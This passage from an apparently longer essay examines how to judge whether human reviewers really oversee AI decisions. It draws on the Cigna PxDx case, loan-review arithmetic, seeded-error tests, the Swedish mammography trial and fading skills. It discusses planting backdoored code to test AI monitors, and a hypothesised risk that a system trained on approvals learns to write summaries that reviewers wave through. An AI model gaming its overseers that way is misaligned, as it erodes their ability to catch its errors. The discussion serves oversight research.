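The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge disagreed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The judge held that a doctor who merely "pushes the button" while an algorithm decides is not making the decision that the plan promises. At 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

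At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed parts of the case, including three patients' claims about PxDx, because the evidence showed that Cigna had not used it on their requests. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, they were still gathering evidence, two named plaintiffs remained, and the trial date was November 30, 2027.

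The 1.2 seconds also don't show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Some denials were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and paid only after an outside doctor reviewed the file. But even if the list was right nearly every time, a doctor who spent about a second on each request can't have contributed to its accuracy.

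A bank could find a sensible minimum review time by timing competent loan officers on files where they find the errors. The minimum would depend on the file's length and the reviewer's experience, and B's 90 seconds might be enough for a short file. It would also depend on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76 percent reliability target, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other needed 29.6 percent.

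Review times above the floor may still show signs of fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviews that take no longer when the AI's work is more complex. Either pattern could also mean that the reviewer has become faster with practice.

### Reasons and evidence

Stated reasons would help the bank tell A from B if someone checks them. B might write that the score counted a debt the applicant repaid in March, and that the other lender confirmed it. A might write that the applicant's income looks unstable. An auditor can check whether each statement is true and justifies the change. In a random sample of 20 changes by each reviewer, the auditor would expect to find about 18 bad changes by A and 4 or 5 by B.

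The same method works poorly for agreements. B's 15 missed errors are among the 955 recommendations B accepted. An auditor who fully reinvestigated 50 of those would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding any of the errors.

Fluent writing doesn't show that a reason is good, because a language model can produce it and people sincerely defend choices they never made. What a reviewer looked at may be better evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which some AI-drafted briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which they looked up a line that exposed it, and they had looked at no such line in any of the 16 reviews in which they let it through. The link won't always be this consistent, because some of the programmers who missed defects in a coding agent's work had the evidence on their screens.

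Mitchell and colleagues propose a related measure, which is whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. For Carla, this could mean calling the other lender more often when the loan is large. Nobody seems to have tested this new measure, and once loan officers know about it, they can make pointless calls to score well on it.

### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test directly measures the ability to catch mistakes. Airports run such tests with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The bank could take 20 files in which the right decision is clear, attach the wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into a loan officer's ordinary work. On average, A would catch 2 of the 20 and B would catch 14.

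The bank must include files with correct recommendations and count how many of those recommendations the reviewer changes. Otherwise, a reviewer who reverses every recommendation would get a perfect score. The bank must also remove the planted mistakes before they affect a real applicant.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests such tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their work. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of its agents' activity and report the share that both its AI monitors and its human reviewers missed. Testing the reviewers alone would ignore nearly everything the agents do, because, by the paper's figure, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. But a good overall score can hide useless human review. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 flaws and the reviewers catch none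 of the other five, the company would report that only 5 percent were missed, even though its reviewers added nothing.

Planted mistakes may also be unlike real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites research finding that they can overstate how well reviewers detect errors, probably in part because the people planting them choose mistakes that are easy to invent, such as a mistyped digit. The participants who checked emissions figures caught most typing errors but missed most errors of substance, so a test made of typing errors would have greatly overstated their ability. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

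An alternative is to track real mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, how severe it was, and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. This avoids artificial errors, but it counts only the defects that somebody finds. Complaints are an especially incomplete source. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. People who don't appeal may not know how, or may think the bill is too small to dispute.

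### When the right answer is unknown or disputed

In the loan example, we know which 50 recommendations are wrong, but a real bank usually doesn't. It learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. A loan officer who is much too strict may therefore never see evidence of a mistake. Even a default doesn't prove that approving the loan was wrong, since some good risks default. The bank could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, though it might lose money on them.

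People sometimes disagree about what the right answer is. Sánchez describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for additional care. It used past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

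The algorithm was accurate when judged by spending. A nurse who overrode it for a very ill patient with low past bills would have lowered her score on any test that also used spending as its standard. In a case like this, her stated reason is better evidence of judgment than her score, because other people can examine the reason and decide that the standard is wrong.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

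Reviewer B can become harmful if the AI improves, even if B performs as well as before. If only 10 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, B would correct 7 of them but make about 10 correct ones wrong, leaving about 13 errors instead of 10. To reduce errors at that error rate, a reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and B is only 66 times as likely.

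Faas and colleagues point out that organizations use only AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to detect. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with ordinary reference sources had a median score of 74 percent, and those who could also use GPT-4 had a median of 76 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have written poor prompts. The trial did not test these explanations, and it used only six cases.

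A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be better at finding a particular kind of mistake. Carla may know that a local factory is about to close, which the AI can't learn from the file. The bank could let her reverse recommendations for reasons like this and send her other objections to a second person. To decide where her veto helps, the bank would have to measure her accuracy separately for different kinds of error.

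An organization may also conclude that some work no longer needs review. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how much evidence this takes. If a system makes mistakes at rate *q*, the chance that *n* independent checks find none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*qn*) when *q* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *qn* is about 3, so an organization that will accept an error rate of *q* needs about 3/*q* checks without an error. In the paper's experiment, 140 briefs without an error showed with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below 2.1 percent.

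### Joint performance in the mammography trial

Sweden's large mammography trial may look like proof that doctors can oversee AI well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent when two radiologists read each mammogram without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer. Detection improved while human effort fell. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, and interim results had shown 44 percent less reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

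These measures show how well the radiologists and the AI did together, not how well the radiologists oversaw the AI. For example, the AI at one hospital might find 80 of 100 cancers by itself, and the radiologists might agree with whatever it marks. At another hospital, a weaker AI might find 60, and the radiologists might find half of the 40 it missed. Both hospitals find 80 cancers, but the radiologists at the first catch none of the AI's misses.

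To measure oversight, researchers would have to record the AI's result for each mammogram, then count how many of its misses the radiologists caught and how many of its correct marks they dismissed. The trial's main comparison is between radiologists with and without AI, so it measures only how much the AI helped the radiologists.

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system should care most about joint performance, because that is what affects patients. Oversight matters when conditions change. If a software update made the AI worse, the first hospital would start missing more cancers and its radiologists probably wouldn't notice.

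### Skills that fade

A reviewer who passes a seeded-error test this year may fail it next year. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

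Their paper argues a position from other people's research, much of it about using AI in general rather than reviewing its output. The short before-and-after study of Polish endoscopists is probably the most direct evidence that skills fade in this way.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the system on them, the system may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then object less and less, and the falling override rate would look like progress. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

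An organization can check whether reviewers are losing skill by having them do some of the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a periodic test of how many planted errors reviewers catch unaided. Sánchez supports such audits but notes that nobody knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell A from B, but a bank would need roughly 350 in each period to reliably detect a drop in B's catch rate from 70 to 60 percent.

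An easier source of evidence is the decision a reviewer records before seeing the AI's recommendation. If Carla always records hers first, the bank gets a continuous record of her unaided judgment. It can also see when she changed her decision from "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the AI recommend refusal, and check whether she was right to change it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data for performance reviews. They suggest responding to missed test errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If the bank instead punished Carla for missing them, she would have a reason to look for planted errors rather than study the application.

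### Vetoing and authoring

Suppose an AI drafts a letter telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan. Carla checks every stated reason against the file and would stop the letter if one were false. All of them are true, so she sends it unchanged. Her oversight is complete, but she isn't the letter's author, because every sentence would have been the same without her.

Someone who reviews an AI-drafted letter and never uses her veto can still have overseen it fully, if she would have stopped the letter had it been wrong. Whether she is also its author depends on what she contributed to the text, and an unused veto contributes nothing. Similarly, a film censor who watches every scene closely and has the power to ban the film is not its director.

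Using the veto doesn't necessarily make Carla an author either. If she rejects the letter without comment and the AI writes another, she has ruled out one version and left the AI to decide what replaces it. Her claim is stronger if her reason for rejecting the letter shapes the replacement, as Ben's did when he told the model about the new meters. Even then, she would have a claim to the letter's main point but not to the copyright in its sentences.

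Carla still deserves credit for deciding to send the letter. Her decision could have changed the result, so the judgment-based criterion covers it. She should be credited for reviewing the letter, not for writing it, because if the bank named reviewers as authors of every letter they approved, it would be rewarding them for not using their veto. That would conflict with Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that the person who oversees an AI system should not benefit when its output is approved.
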